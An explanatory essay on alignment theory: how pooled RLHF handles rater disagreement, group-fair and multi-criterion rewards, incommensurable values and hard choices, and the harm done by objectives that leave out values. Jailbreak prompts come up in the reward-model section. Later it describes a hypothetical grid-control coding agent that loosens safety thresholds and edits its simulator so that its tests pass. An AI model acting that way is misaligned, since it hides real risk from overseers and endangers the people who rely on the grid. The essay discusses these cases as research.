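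Training a chatbot to copy raters' verdicts also rewards raters for exaggerating their preferences. Tom picks the less detailed answer about 95% of the time, and if he picked it every time, he would shift the chatbot further toward the answers he prefers. This incentive disappears only if raters already choose with perfect consistency.

Wojtowicz and colleagues applied the method to four sets of real choices: which patient should get a kidney, which organisation should get donated food, whom a car should spare in a trolley problem, and which chatbot answer is better. They estimated each person's preferences separately, then calculated how much welfare would be lost if a randomly chosen person decided each case. Pooled RLHF approaches this random-person rule as raters become more consistent, provided each rater's share of the judgments is the same for every question.

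| Choices | Average welfare lost | Average gap between majority and minority |
|---|---|---|
| Kidneys | 15.7% | 66 points |
| Chatbot answers | 26.0% | 60 points |
| Donated food | 31.0% | 52 points |
| Trolley problems | 41.8% | 41 points |

The loss is larger where opinion is more evenly divided. For kidneys and food, people mostly agreed about which features count in an option's favour but disagreed about how much they count. For trolley problems and chatbot answers, people disagreed more often about whether a feature counts for or against an option.

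The chatbot data came from 2,387 raters. Pooled RLHF, the random-person rule, and even the model with the highest average welfare would each leave some of them worse off than a coin toss would. Setting a minimum removed these harms but lowered average welfare. Most of that drop came from protecting a small number of people with unusual preferences.

A minimum protects people only as well as the researchers have estimated their preferences. The estimates correctly predicted 88% of new choices about kidneys, but only 60% in trolley problems, where guessing would get 50%. A guarantee gives little protection to someone whose preferences are that uncertain. The assumption that utility is a weighted sum seems less of a worry. When the researchers let utility change nonlinearly with each feature, predictions of kidney choices improved slightly, and using the simpler model reduced welfare by at most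 4% in any of the four sets.

### Learning who said what

Wojtowicz and colleagues needed many choices from each person, but even two can help. In the example of X and Y, suppose each rater judges the same pair twice. If raters are split 60–40, both verdicts favour X about 47% of the time, compared with 28% if everyone mildly prefers X. We can therefore distinguish these two populations, which we could not do with one verdict per rater.

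Shirali and colleagues use pairs of verdicts to estimate how much raters disagree, and then correct for it. Write S for the Bradley–Terry curve, which turns a difference in utility into a chance of winning, and S″ for its second derivative. Then approximately:

share of wins = S(average difference) + ½ × S″(average difference) × variance of the differences

Standard training leaves out the second term. Without that term, the example's average difference of −2.8 would give X only 6% of wins, so when X wins 53%, standard training fits an average that favours X. Including the term moves the prediction in the right direction, but with a variance of 34.6 it goes up to 88%, which is much too high. The approximation works better when disagreements are milder.

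Asking every group about every pair allows an exact method, which trains only on unanimous verdicts. Suppose each panel has five raters, three who prefer X by 2 units of utility and two who prefer Y by 10. A unanimous panel is about 1.2 million times as likely to have chosen Y as X, so training on unanimous verdicts leads to the answer with the higher average utility. But only about one panel in 600 is unanimous. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three groups, any method that trains the chatbot directly on the verdicts and reliably finds the answer with the highest average utility has to discard the disagreements.

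This method was tested on a language model with three invented groups of users, one preferring long text, one short and one medium-length. The reward model's ranking matched average utility in 93.9% of cases, compared with 89.6% for pooling. A less wasteful alternative is to train a reward model for each group and average the scores, but this takes more computing and storage and requires knowing which group each rater belongs to.

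*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) also recommends learning rewards separately for each group, after finding that pooling served minority groups worse. The experiment used controlled data and fixed groups, so it does not show how well this would work in a commercial chatbot.

### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty and colleagues ran an experiment with film reviews in which most of the simulated raters wanted positive reviews and a minority wanted short ones. A model trained on a single reward wrote very positive reviews and ignored length. If each group has its own reward model instead, a company can choose another way to combine the groups' preferences.

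Their alternative is to train the model to raise the average reward of whichever group has the lowest. An algorithm finds the groups by repeatedly assigning raters to groups and refitting each group's reward model, so nobody has to label the groups in advance.

As with Maya and Leo, the result depends on each group's zero point, which comparisons do not reveal. If each group in our example has a reward of 0 for the answer it likes less, the chatbot should give X 83% of the time. If we then add 5 to both of the minority's rewards, the minority's choices stay the same, but the chatbot should always give X. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only a weighted average of the groups' rewards avoids this dependence on arbitrary zero points.

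Focusing on the lowest-scoring group may not be the best way to help that group. *APPA* (2026) compared this approach with one that adjusts each group's weight during training. Focusing on the lowest score produced fairly even results across groups, but the worst-served group's score and the average score were both lower than with adjustable weights. The paper proposed the adjustable-weight method itself, so an independent comparison would be useful.

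### Different answers for different people

A chatbot can avoid some of these conflicts by using information about its users. If half of users want X and half want Y, a policy that responds to everyone the same way satisfies half of them on average, while a chatbot that can distinguish the two groups can satisfy everyone.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends Nash learning to users who belong to several overlapping groups, such as students and people who have asked for brief answers. The algorithm needs only one comparison per user, and with enough data it meets Gölz and colleagues' bound within every group at once. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite answer, the group loses almost nothing. In a test with people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group's distortion was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for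 ordinary Nash learning.

Smaller groups need more data, and the guarantee doesn't improve if knowing a person's group doesn't help predict what they want. Personalisation also means that users no longer share a common answer. Different answers are fine for coffee recommendations, but two users who ask whether a vaccine is safe should not get different facts to suit their preferences. Personalisation also can't settle who gets a kidney, because people disagree about a single decision that affects others.

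### Several criteria in one reward

Pooling causes a similar problem when raters apply different criteria. In a public dataset from Anthropic, some raters judged which of two answers was more helpful and others judged which was less harmful. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each set of judgments and on both together, then tested the models on *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

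| Verdicts used in training | Scores the harmful answer higher on jailbreaks | Agrees with raters about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, pooled | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, with a range of scores | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The pooled model often let an answer's helpfulness make up for its harm. For the last row, the researchers trained a model that gives each answer a range of possible scores, then used a score near the bottom of that range. Answers that are helpful but harmful have a wide range, so they score badly. This nearly halved the failures but lowered helpfulness by two percentage points, and it did not require information about which criterion each rater had used.

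Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object more generally that training methods treat people's judgements about a particular norm, such as harmlessness, as their overall preferences. Someone who marks an answer as less harmful may still prefer to receive the other one.

Developers can collect judgments on each criterion separately and combine the scores later. For its Llama 2 chatbots in 2023, Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, and used the safety score alone when it was low or the prompt was risky. DeepSeek's 2025 report on its R1 model describes simply adding a reward for correct answers to a reward for keeping to a single language. The language reward made the reasoning easier to read but slightly reduced performance.

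Adding scores together loses the information about which criterion an answer has met. Suppose a model earns one point for a correct solution and one for staying under a length limit. A correct solution that is too long and a wrong solution within the limit both score 1, so training encourages them equally.

A common training method, which DeepSeek also used, can erase the difference between meeting one criterion and meeting both. The model writes several answers to each prompt, and the software subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If one of two answers meets neither criterion and the other meets one, their rewards of 0 and 1 become −1 and +1. If the better answer meets both, the rewards of 0 and 2 also become −1 and +1, so it gets no extra credit for meeting the second criterion.

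Rescaling the scores on each criterion separately before adding them fixes this, because the better answer then gets +1 in the first case and +2 in the second. Nvidia researchers reported in January 2026 that, in tests on tool use, mathematics and coding, this method worked better than rescaling the sum.

The long correct solution and the short wrong one can still tie. A designer can break the tie by awarding the point for length only to correct solutions, so that the first scores 1 and the second scores 0. The model then learns nothing about length from problems it cannot solve.

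## Values without a common scale

If two options tie, a designer can change the scoring to separate them. In some apparent ties, however, slightly improving one option still does not make it better than the other. The completeness condition in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem rules out such cases, but philosophers have argued since the 1980s about whether they exist.

Two values are *incommensurable* if no common unit measures both. Two options are *incomparable* if neither is better and they are not equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) gives liberty and equality as an example of incommensurable values, and studying to become a lawyer or a philosopher as an example of incomparable options. Many writers, including Wang, also call options "incommensurable", which makes the two ideas easy to confuse.

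Options can be easy to compare even when the values involved are incommensurable. Suppose no single unit measures both lives and fair access to ambulances. Policy C saves 80 lives a year and reaches 80% of outer-district calls in time, while D saves 20 and reaches 85%. C is clearly better, even without a common unit. Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, makes the same point about watching television and falling in love. We may have no unit for the enjoyment we get from each, but few of us would struggle to choose between them.

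### The small-improvement argument

Policies A and C are harder to compare. A saves 100 lives and reaches 40% of calls. Suppose an official has studied the forecasts and judges that neither policy is better. Engineers then find a way to save one more life a year under A without changing its coverage. If she still doesn't think the improved policy, A-plus, is better than C, we can argue as follows:

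1. Neither A nor C is better than the other.
2. A-plus is better than A.
3. A-plus is not better than C.
4. If A and C were equally good, anything better than A would also be better than C.
5. So A and C are not equally good.

Derek Parfit and the legal philosopher Joseph Raz both used this test in the 1980s. No weighted sum can produce the official's pattern of judgements, because A and C tie only if a percentage point is worth exactly half a life, and in that case one extra life puts A-plus ahead.

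The third premise is the most doubtful, since the official may be unable to judge such a small difference. Goodman, following the Oxford philosopher Ruth Chang, therefore uses a case in which the chooser seems to know everything relevant. Someone has tasted an apple pie and a lemon sorbet, cares only about which is tastier to her, and finds neither tastier. She prefers the pie with whipped cream to the pie without it, but the cream does not make the pie tastier than the sorbet.

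In *Small amendment arguments*, Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) work out which conditions of rationality a small amendment argument needs to reveal a gap in someone's ranking. They conclude that the argument need not show any obstacle to choosing rationally.

### What could explain the gap

Raz thought that some options cannot be compared. His best evidence was that people refuse to compare them. He argued that someone who would name a price for a friendship does not understand friendship, so the refusal is part of what makes friendship the kind of good it is. But a person may also refuse to sell a friendship because it is worth more to her than any sum of money, which is a comparison. The argument also fits the ambulance case poorly, because an official can weigh lives against coverage without betraying either.

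Chang (1997), in *Incomparability and Practical Reason*, argued that nothing of value is ever incomparable with anything else. Her best-known argument uses a chain of small changes. C is clearly better than a version of policy A that reaches 40% of calls but saves only 40 lives, so the two are comparable. Adding one life at a time until this version saves 100 turns it into A. Chang thinks that such a small change cannot make comparable options incomparable, so A and C must be comparable. If neither is better and they are not equal, a fourth relation must hold between them, which she calls *parity*. Options on a par differ in kind but have roughly similar value overall. Parity is not transitive, because A-plus can be on a par with C, and C with A, although A-plus is better than A.

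We should be suspicious of chains like this. Removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else, so the same reasoning would wrongly count a single grain as a heap. The British philosopher John Broome argued in the 1990s that the gap is a case of *vagueness*. On this view, the meaning of "better overall" limits the exchange rate between lives and coverage to some range but doesn't fix it exactly, much as the meaning of "tall" doesn't fix an exact minimum height.

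Broome's argument concerns the edges of the gap. As the number of lives saved under A rises, C does not seem to stop being better at any precise point. Suppose that at 95 lives it is unclear whether C is better, but clear that A is not. Then there is some reason to call C better and no reason to call A better, which according to Broome would make C better after all. That contradicts the supposition that it was unclear whether C is better. So if the edges are blurred, the whole region between them must be vague, with no part where it is plainly false that either policy is better. Critics deny that having slightly more reason to call one option better is enough to make it better.

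The remaining possibility is that the options are comparable but an official does not know how they compare. If you lift two suitcases and cannot tell which is heavier, adding a paperback to one may not help, even though their weights are comparable. The official's hesitation over A-plus and C might feel the same.

In *The case for comparability*, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl argue from language that a complete ranking exists. They claim that every comparative in ordinary language follows the same rule as "taller" and "better", so that if two things are not equally good, one must be better. They note elsewhere that linguists who study comparatives widely assume this. If they are right, an apparent gap in the ranking could still come from vagueness or ignorance, but not from incomparability or parity.

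Wang considers the ignorance view a minority position and rejects it, using Jean-Paul Sartre's story of a student who had to choose between fighting the Nazis and staying with his elderly mother. Wang thinks the choice would have remained hard even if the student had known exactly how much he would contribute and how his mother would fare. A defender of the ignorance view would reply that the student still wouldn't know how much each consequence matters. The dessert example is less open to this reply, although people can misjudge even their own pleasure. A bigger difficulty for the ignorance view is explaining what would make a percentage point worth 0.513 lives rather than 0.514. A suitcase's weight depends on its contents, but it is unclear what the exchange rate would depend on.

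### The case for a complete ranking

Economists often reply that choices reveal exchange rates, whatever people say. Suppose the official chooses A over C one year and C over A-plus the next. Her first choice implies a rate of at most 0.5 lives per point. Her second gives up 21 lives for 40 points, which implies a rate of at least 0.525. An economist would say she changed her mind or made a mistake. The official might say neither choice expressed a rate, because she did not think either policy was better. We can infer the rates from her choices only if we assume that she always chooses what she thinks is at least as good as the alternative.

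A more serious argument is that gaps can leave a person worse off by her own standards. Suppose the city has A-plus, and a consultant proposes switching to C. The official does not think C is worse, so she does not object. The consultant then proposes A, and she does not object to that either. The city now saves one life fewer than it did under A-plus. If the official will pay something to restore A-plus, the consultant can begin again. Philosophers call this kind of exploitation a *money pump*. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) defends using money pumps to support completeness as well as transitivity.

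The obvious response is that the gap permits these swaps but doesn't require them, so the official can keep A-plus or stop at C. To answer this, Gustafsson needs a principle of caution, roughly that the official should not begin a series of choices that could leave her with something worse but not with anything better. Critics find this excessive because she controls the later choice and has no need to avoid C if she can safely stop there.

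She can also adopt a rule never to settle on an option that is worse than one she has already rejected. Under this rule, she must refuse A after giving up A-plus for C. She can still move between policies that she cannot rank, but nobody can lead her to a worse version of a policy she once had.

Under this rule, she now acts as though C were better than A. But if she had started with C-plus, which reaches 81% of calls, and exchanged it for A, the same rule would make her refuse C. No fixed ranking of the policies produces both refusals, so the rule does not complete her ranking. A ranking of whole histories could produce both, because it can treat "A after rejecting A-plus" as a different outcome from "A". However, if any detail of the past can count as part of the outcome, almost any behaviour becomes consistent.

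The rule's main drawback is that what someone may choose depends on the options they had before. A new official who inherits C and has never heard of A-plus may switch to A, while her predecessor may not, even though both face the same choice with the same forecasts. Gustafsson's book argues against *resolute choice*, which means sticking to an earlier plan when one would not choose it afresh. The objection is reasonable for people, who may wonder why a lost opportunity should bind them. Software can at least follow the rule easily, because it can store every option it has rejected.

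Whether preferences are incomplete or indeterminate also affects other arguments about rationality. *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* argues that the money-pump argument for transitivity fails if rational people may have incomplete preferences, but works if their preferences must be complete and may be indeterminate. The second view is closer to Broome's.

### Software that never finds a choice hard

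The official's judgements are a problem for every objective function, not only for weighted sums, because any two numbers must either be equal or have one larger than the other. If the software gives A and C the same number and gives A-plus a higher number than A, then A-plus also beats C. The software can rank A first, rank C first or declare a tie that one more life would break, but it cannot leave A and C unranked.

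Wang's *Identification Problem* is that AI agents built to optimise cannot tell a hard choice from an easy one or a tie. Listing the Pareto frontier does not help, because both options can be undominated in all three cases. Nobody would hesitate between C and D, yet both are undominated. Someone might be exactly indifferent between three apples with four oranges and one apple with seven oranges, and both of those bundles are undominated too.

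Measures of a model's confidence don't reliably identify a gap either, because a model that gives two options equal probability may lack information, be indifferent or face a gap. A language model can write that a choice is hard and explain why, but Wang replies that it is predicting what a decision-maker would write, and that existing studies of language models' choices assume the models either prefer one option or are indifferent. Researchers could ask a model about A and C, then about A-plus and C, and see whether its answer changes. This would help to distinguish a gap from a tie, but not from ignorance, which is also hard to distinguish from a gap in people.

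Wang gives three reasons to care. First, we may distrust an agent that finds nothing hard, as we would distrust Sartre's student if he had found his decision easy. Second, records of choices can mislead a system that learns from them. Someone who picks Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday may have preferred it, picked it arbitrarily or come to prefer it after more thought, and the record is the same in each case. Third, a group of experts might agree completely that a range of weights is acceptable and that no single set is correct, but be unable to express this in a system that needs exact weights.

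That last problem seems the most serious. Wang concedes that people have long used ordinary software that treats no choice as hard, without distrusting it for that reason.

One remedy for hard choices is to let the software stop and ask a person. This suits decisions that are rare and slow, such as where a city stations its ambulances. It would be dangerous in a self-driving car, which might face hard choices continually and would have to return control to a driver with no time to think. Wang points out that in many fields, handing back the hard choices would defeat the purpose of automation.

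### A panel of weights

Wang sketches a way for software to identify hard choices. The method builds on work by the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who explain gaps by supposing that several rankings of the options are permissible. They compare a person who is torn between options to a jury that disagrees. In Wang's version, the software contains several scoring models with slightly different weights. If every model scores the same option highest, the software ranks it first. If every model scores two options equally, the software ranks them as equal. If the models produce different rankings, the software reports a hard choice.

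Suppose the city's panel has three members, who value a percentage point at 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 lives:

| Lives per point | A | A-plus | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 116 | 117 | 112 | 54 |
| 0.5 | 120 | 121 | 120 | 62.5 |
| 0.6 | 124 | 125 | 128 | 71 |

All three members rank A-plus above A, and C above D. They disagree about whether A or C is better, and still disagree when A-plus replaces A, so the panel reproduces the official's judgements. If a better version of A saved 105 lives, all three would prefer it to C.

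Somebody still has to choose the range. If the highest rate were 0.52 instead of 0.6, the panel would unanimously prefer A-plus to C but still be divided over A and C. The city now has two debatable numbers instead of one, but its officials may find it easier to agree that a rate is unreasonable than that it is exactly right.

The panel's results also do not show why its members disagree. Engineers already use ranges of weights when they believe that one set is correct but do not know which. Wang stresses that the proposed panel does not depend on this assumption. The arithmetic can be the same in both cases, but what the city should do next depends on whether a correct rate exists. More research might find the rate if it exists, but would waste money if it does not. The proposal is untested, and running several models would be slower and more expensive than running one.

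After a system recognises a hard choice, it still has to resolve it, which Wang calls the *Resolution Problem*. Resolving a choice here means forming a preference by deliberating, where there was none before. A person may do this by reconsidering what she wants from life, and may be somewhat changed as a result. Software can end the choice by tossing a coin or falling back on a single set of weights, but this does not resolve it. Some systems do modify their own reward functions, but within a framework that people have designed for their own purposes.

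Wang doubts that we should want more than this. An AI system that could revise its objectives might do so in ways we would regret, and its decisions would be harder to explain. Accountability may be a reason to want more. A coin toss breaks the link between a decision and whatever made it, so if we ever want to hold AI agents responsible for hard choices, they may have to resolve those choices themselves. Wang admits that most philosophers are sceptical of the premise and leaves the question open. In the ambulance case there seems to be little to gain, because software that developed its own preference between A and C would be taking over the council's job.

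### Goodman and Chang on commitment

Goodman goes further and concludes that hard choices set a limit on AI that no technical advance can remove. Machine learning requires an objective function, and no scores can represent how options on a par compare. Goodman also uses this argument against Russell's proposal that machines learn our preferences from our behaviour. If a person has no preference until she chooses, the machine has nothing to learn beforehand. Goodman cites psychological research in which people's preferences depended on how researchers asked about them, as happened with the two methods of scoring health.

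Goodman's main example is the design of a fair hiring algorithm. He cites a survey that found more than twenty definitions of fairness in machine learning. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved that some of the most attractive definitions generally conflict. Suppose a tool gives each applicant either an 80% or a 20% chance of being suitable, and these figures are accurate for both men and women. If 60% of the men and 40% of the women are suitable, two-thirds of the men and one-third of the women must receive the higher score. The suitable men score 73% on average and the suitable women 60%. Closing this gap between equally suitable people would make the scores inaccurate for at least one sex. The conflict disappears only if the groups have the same share of suitable applicants or the tool predicts perfectly.

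Goodman concludes that such definitions are on a par, so people have to commit to one. The proof does not establish that they are on a par, because two goals can conflict even when one is clearly more important, as with lives and coverage under C and D. Even if the definitions are on a par, a machine can apply the one people choose, as Goodman accepts. The limit is therefore more about who sets the objective than about what the machine can do with it.

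In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang proposes that machines recognise hard choices and involve people in them. Much depends on her claim that parity differs from uncertainty, incomparability and vagueness about what "better" means. In those three cases, she thinks nothing about the options themselves forbids tossing a coin, but she thinks it is never permissible to do so when the options are on a par. Wang disagrees, and tossing a coin does seem harmless when choosing between Lisbon and Barcelona. Chang's claim is more plausible for choices that shape a life or a city.

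Chang's reason is that a person can commit to an option in a hard choice, and a coin cannot. In a 2025 talk, summarised in Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, she distinguished *committing* from *drifting*. Suppose Harry, Tom and Dick are on a par as partners. Someone who commits to Harry makes him the best partner for her. If she only drifts into living with him, he remains on a par with the others. A machine may predict which man she would commit to, but on Chang's view the prediction cannot replace the commitment, because Harry is not the best partner for her until she commits. In *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview in Oxford's student newspaper Cherwell, she warns that on the present path "we are definitely going to get AI misalignment".

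This describes marriage better than ambulance policy, because an official's commitment to fair access does not make C better for a resident who dies under it. A city can instead decide through a procedure that its residents have reason to accept, and its council can vote for C without believing that C was better all along. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) argue along similar lines in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* that mathematics alone cannot resolve vagueness about what makes a system safe or ethical, and that people must deliberate about the politics of developing it and the setting in which it will operate.

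### Legal work and language models

Allan McCay, who writes about law and technology, argues in *Apples and Oranges* (2025) that incommensurable values could slow the automation of legal work, where people have to weigh justice against efficiency or rights against risk. McCay does not expect them to stop it. An AI system that excelled in other areas but could not respond rationally to such conflicts would be only what McCay calls "superish", not truly superintelligent.

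The argument needs a standard for responding rationally when no formula gives the answer. McCay suggests a kind of Turing test, and in a later post, *An incommensurability benchmark*, asks readers what a good benchmark would look like. One could include the small-improvement test and comparisons that should be easy for a sensible system, such as C and D. Passing would show that a model's judgements have the right structure, but not that its reasons are good. Even good reasons would not be enough in court, because when the considerations on both sides are close, the parties accept the result partly because a judge had the authority to decide. A more capable model would not acquire that authority by reasoning better.

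Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested in 2024 that language models can overcome errors in their training data because truths fit together and lies do not. For example, a model that knows Paris is west of Prague can infer that Prague is east of Paris and reject a text that denies it. In *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, Queloz doubts that truths about values support each other in this way. Honesty may require telling a friend something that kindness requires keeping quiet. Neither requirement refutes the other, and we may regret failing whichever one we don't follow. A model therefore cannot treat the conflict as a sign of a mistake in its data, and a developer who filters the data until they are consistent may remove the conflicts the model needed to learn about.

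Researchers have tried to preserve conflicts between values. Queloz discusses Kaleido, a model trained on about 218,000 values, rights and duties linked to 31,000 situations. When a user describes a lie that would protect a friend's feelings, Kaleido generates a hundred considerations, removes irrelevant and repeated ones, and estimates whether each of the rest supports or opposes the lie. It also scores their relevance, but the training examples came from GPT-4, so the score mostly reflects how likely GPT-4 was to mention a consideration, not how important it is.

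Even so, models need not be poor at ethics. People learn to handle conflicts between honesty and kindness from many particular cases, without a consistent theory, and a model might generalise from cases too. Experiments would be needed to show how well it does so, and Queloz reports none.

Queloz also argues that even a model with excellent moral judgement could not decide for us. When a person asks "What should I do?" as a request for advice, someone else can answer, but she still has to decide whether to act on the advice in light of what is most important to her. Queloz accepts that this would be true even if all values fitted together, though conflicts between them leave her more to decide. The argument works best for decisions like choosing a career, where part of the point is that the choice is one's own. It is weaker for decisions like where to park an ambulance, because it matters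 less to a resident waiting for one whether the location was chosen by somebody's authentic judgement.

### Acting without ranking

A sceptic can accept that some options cannot be ranked and still deny that this matters, because a system has to act. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) raises this objection to systems that keep a list of undominated options, and argues that to act, such a system must weight the values, pick arbitrarily or ask a person. Spizzirri thinks that weighting brings back the common scale, arbitrary picking gives up on alignment with human values, and asking about every decision is impractical.

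However, the city can choose an option without ranking it first. If it ranks A above C, it is committed to preferring A-plus to C, and to choosing A again next year if nothing changes. If it merely picks A, it has neither commitment. It can tell residents that C was just as defensible, and it can switch to C when they ask without admitting a mistake. The city can also pick arbitrarily between A and C while refusing to consider D, so picking this way doesn't abandon its values.

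The sceptic has a better argument when a system makes many decisions. Suppose two districts have equal numbers of calls. In the first, the city can gain 40 points of coverage but would lose 18 lives, or 0.45 lives per point. In the second, it would lose 22 lives for the same gain, or 0.55 per point. Both rates lie within the panel's range, so both choices are hard. If the software tosses a coin for each district, a quarter of the time it will increase coverage only in the second. The city will then lose 22 lives for a gain it could have made by losing 18, which would never happen with a fixed exchange rate.

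The software can avoid the mistake without a fixed rate by comparing combined plans. If it doesn't matter which district benefits, buying coverage only in the second district is worse than buying it only in the first, so the software can rule out buying only in the second. Three plans remain: buy in neither district, only in the first, or in both. With hundreds of such districts, every remaining plan buys the cheapest coverage first, and the plans differ only in where they stop. Each stopping point corresponds to a range of exchange rates, so a system that avoids waste will act as though it had a fixed rate.

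The sceptic is right to that extent, but the council may still regard several stopping points as equally defensible. It can adopt one to keep this year's decisions consistent and switch to another next year without having been wrong about what a life is worth.

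## What is lost when a value is left out of the number

A panel of weights, like a single score, covers only the values someone included. If an omitted value needs the same money, time or attention as the measured ones, software that maximises the score will take those resources away from it.

Suppose a carer has ten hours a week to spend with Cora, a council home-care client. The carer spends *m* hours on tasks the council counts, such as meals and medication, and *u* hours keeping Cora company, which the council does not count. Each further hour of either adds less than the one before, so let the true value of the week be √*m* + √*u*. The council's scheduling software maximises *m*.

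| Hours on tasks (*m*) | Hours of company (*u*) | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

Moving the first three hours from company to tasks helps Cora. At five hours she is still better off than at the start, so an official who tested the policy there would have had good evidence that it worked. At eight hours she is back where she started, and at ten she is much worse off, with the last hour alone accounting for 0.84 of the loss. The council's figures don't show the turning point, because *m* rises by one with every hour.

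### A theorem about omitted values

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a general version of this problem. It describes the world by a list of attributes, each with a lowest possible level. True utility rises with every attribute, but so does a cost that cannot exceed a fixed limit. The objective function leaves out at least one attribute and rises with every attribute it includes. Utility, cost and the objective are all continuous functions.

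Their first theorem is that if the optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest level. The proof is that if Cora still had some company, the software could raise its score by moving a little of that time to tasks, so the score would not yet be at its maximum.

The lowest level of an attribute may not be very bad. The second theorem gives the condition under which omitting an attribute can do unlimited damage. Maximising any incomplete objective will eventually push true utility to or below any chosen level, however low, provided that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds exactly when the problem is *compact*. Roughly, a problem is compact if, for any chosen level of true utility, a large enough change in any direction leads to something that is either not feasible or worse than that level.

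Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a social media feed. True utility is the sum of the feed's scores for advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being, and the squares of the four scores can add up to at most 100. Suppose a chronological feed scores 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16. The best possible feed scores 5 on everything, for a total of 20. Software that maximises only revenue and engagement quality ends at about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0, for a total of 14.1.

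In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth accepts the first theorem but thinks compactness is the wrong condition, because it does not guarantee that anyone ends up worse off than before. If the carer used to spend two hours on tasks, two on company and six in traffic, the week was worth 2.83, and ten hours of tasks and no company would raise that to 3.16. Compactness also excludes every utility function with a limit on how bad things can get, although leaving out a value can clearly do harm within such a limit.

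Neth's alternative condition, *Actual Balance*, requires that some omitted attribute is currently above its minimum and that every feasible state in which it is at its minimum is worse than the present. If both are true, maximising the objective must eventually make things worse than they are now. The condition holds for the carer who starts with eight hours of company and fails for the one who starts in traffic. It is fairly easy to check, because the council does not need to work out what an hour of company is worth. It could ask Cora whether a week with no company would be worse than her present one, however well her meals were cooked. Neither version of the argument establishes how soon the harm will come.

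Adding the missing value to the objective may not protect it if the weights are wrong. Software that maximised 2*m* + *u* would still cut company to nothing, because an hour of tasks always earns two points and an hour of company earns one. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) proves that when the possible levels of each value are bounded, every option on the Pareto frontier ranks first under some objective that increases with every value. So if people would hate one of those options, an objective with the wrong trade-offs could select it. The proof does not show that engineers are likely to build such an objective. A mistake in the weights does less harm when each further hour earns less credit. For example, maximising 2√*m* + √*u* leaves Cora two hours of company and a true value of 4.24.

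In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) are more pessimistic about very capable systems. They imagine a coding agent that helps run an electricity grid and is rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds, then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. Designers can forbid any trick they think of, but there are too many to list. Under the paper's assumptions, a safe objective would need an impractical amount of information about what people want.

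The main assumption is that knowing how good one outcome is reveals nothing about outcomes of a different kind. This seems too strong, since someone who objects to one way of causing a blackout will probably object to most others. Marklund and colleagues also prove that a system with an imperfect objective can improve on the starting point if it pursues that objective weakly enough, much as Cora gains if the carer stops at five hours.

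Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest keeping the omitted attributes at their current levels, or letting people revise the objective as circumstances change. Neth replies that both remedies seem to require measuring the things we left out because we could not measure them. Stopping the optimization when life seems to be getting worse takes less information, and Cora can probably tell when that is happening, though she may notice late.

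### Goodhart's law

This problem and *Goodhart's law* can occur separately, although people often describe the problem as an instance of the law. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when someone uses them for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) credits Keith Hoskin with reformulating the law and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern with popularising it.

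In Cora's case the measure stays accurate, because carers who record ten hours of tasks have done ten hours of tasks. Goodhart's law would apply if carers started to log meals they had not cooked. Inspectors could stop false logging, but that would not give Cora any company.

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguish four ways in which a measure can fail, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the first with a basketball team that picks players by height alone, and the example extends to the others:

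- *Regressional*: height and skill are imperfectly correlated, so the tallest candidates are usually not the most skilled.
- *Extremal*: the correlation breaks down at the extremes, where great height can come with poor health.
- *Causal*: raising the measure does not raise the value, as when players put on thicker soles.
- *Adversarial*: candidates who want a place stand on their toes.

The harm from selecting on an imperfect measure depends on how its errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) treats the measure as the true goal plus an error. If the goal and the error are normally distributed with equal variance, a candidate who scores four points above average is, on average, only two points above average on the true goal, but the top scorer is still the best choice. If huge errors are more common than huge merits, the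 top scores come mostly from errors. The paper roughly calculates that, in such cases, a measure with a correlation of 0.9 with the goal can become counterproductive when used to select fewer than about half the candidates, and that selecting the top 1% safely would take a correlation of 0.99995.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) gives a more reassuring result, proving that over-optimisation does no harm if extreme errors are rare enough and errors are independent of the goal. Independence is a strong assumption, however. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case without it, in which the largest errors occur where the goal is lowest, so pursuing the measure drives the goal to its minimum.

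Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated agents on imperfect rewards in many small artificial worlds. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as the agents optimised the imperfect one harder. They generated the rewards at random, so we should not expect the same percentage in practice, but the fall is common enough to justify their proposal to stop training early.

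### What numbers tend to miss

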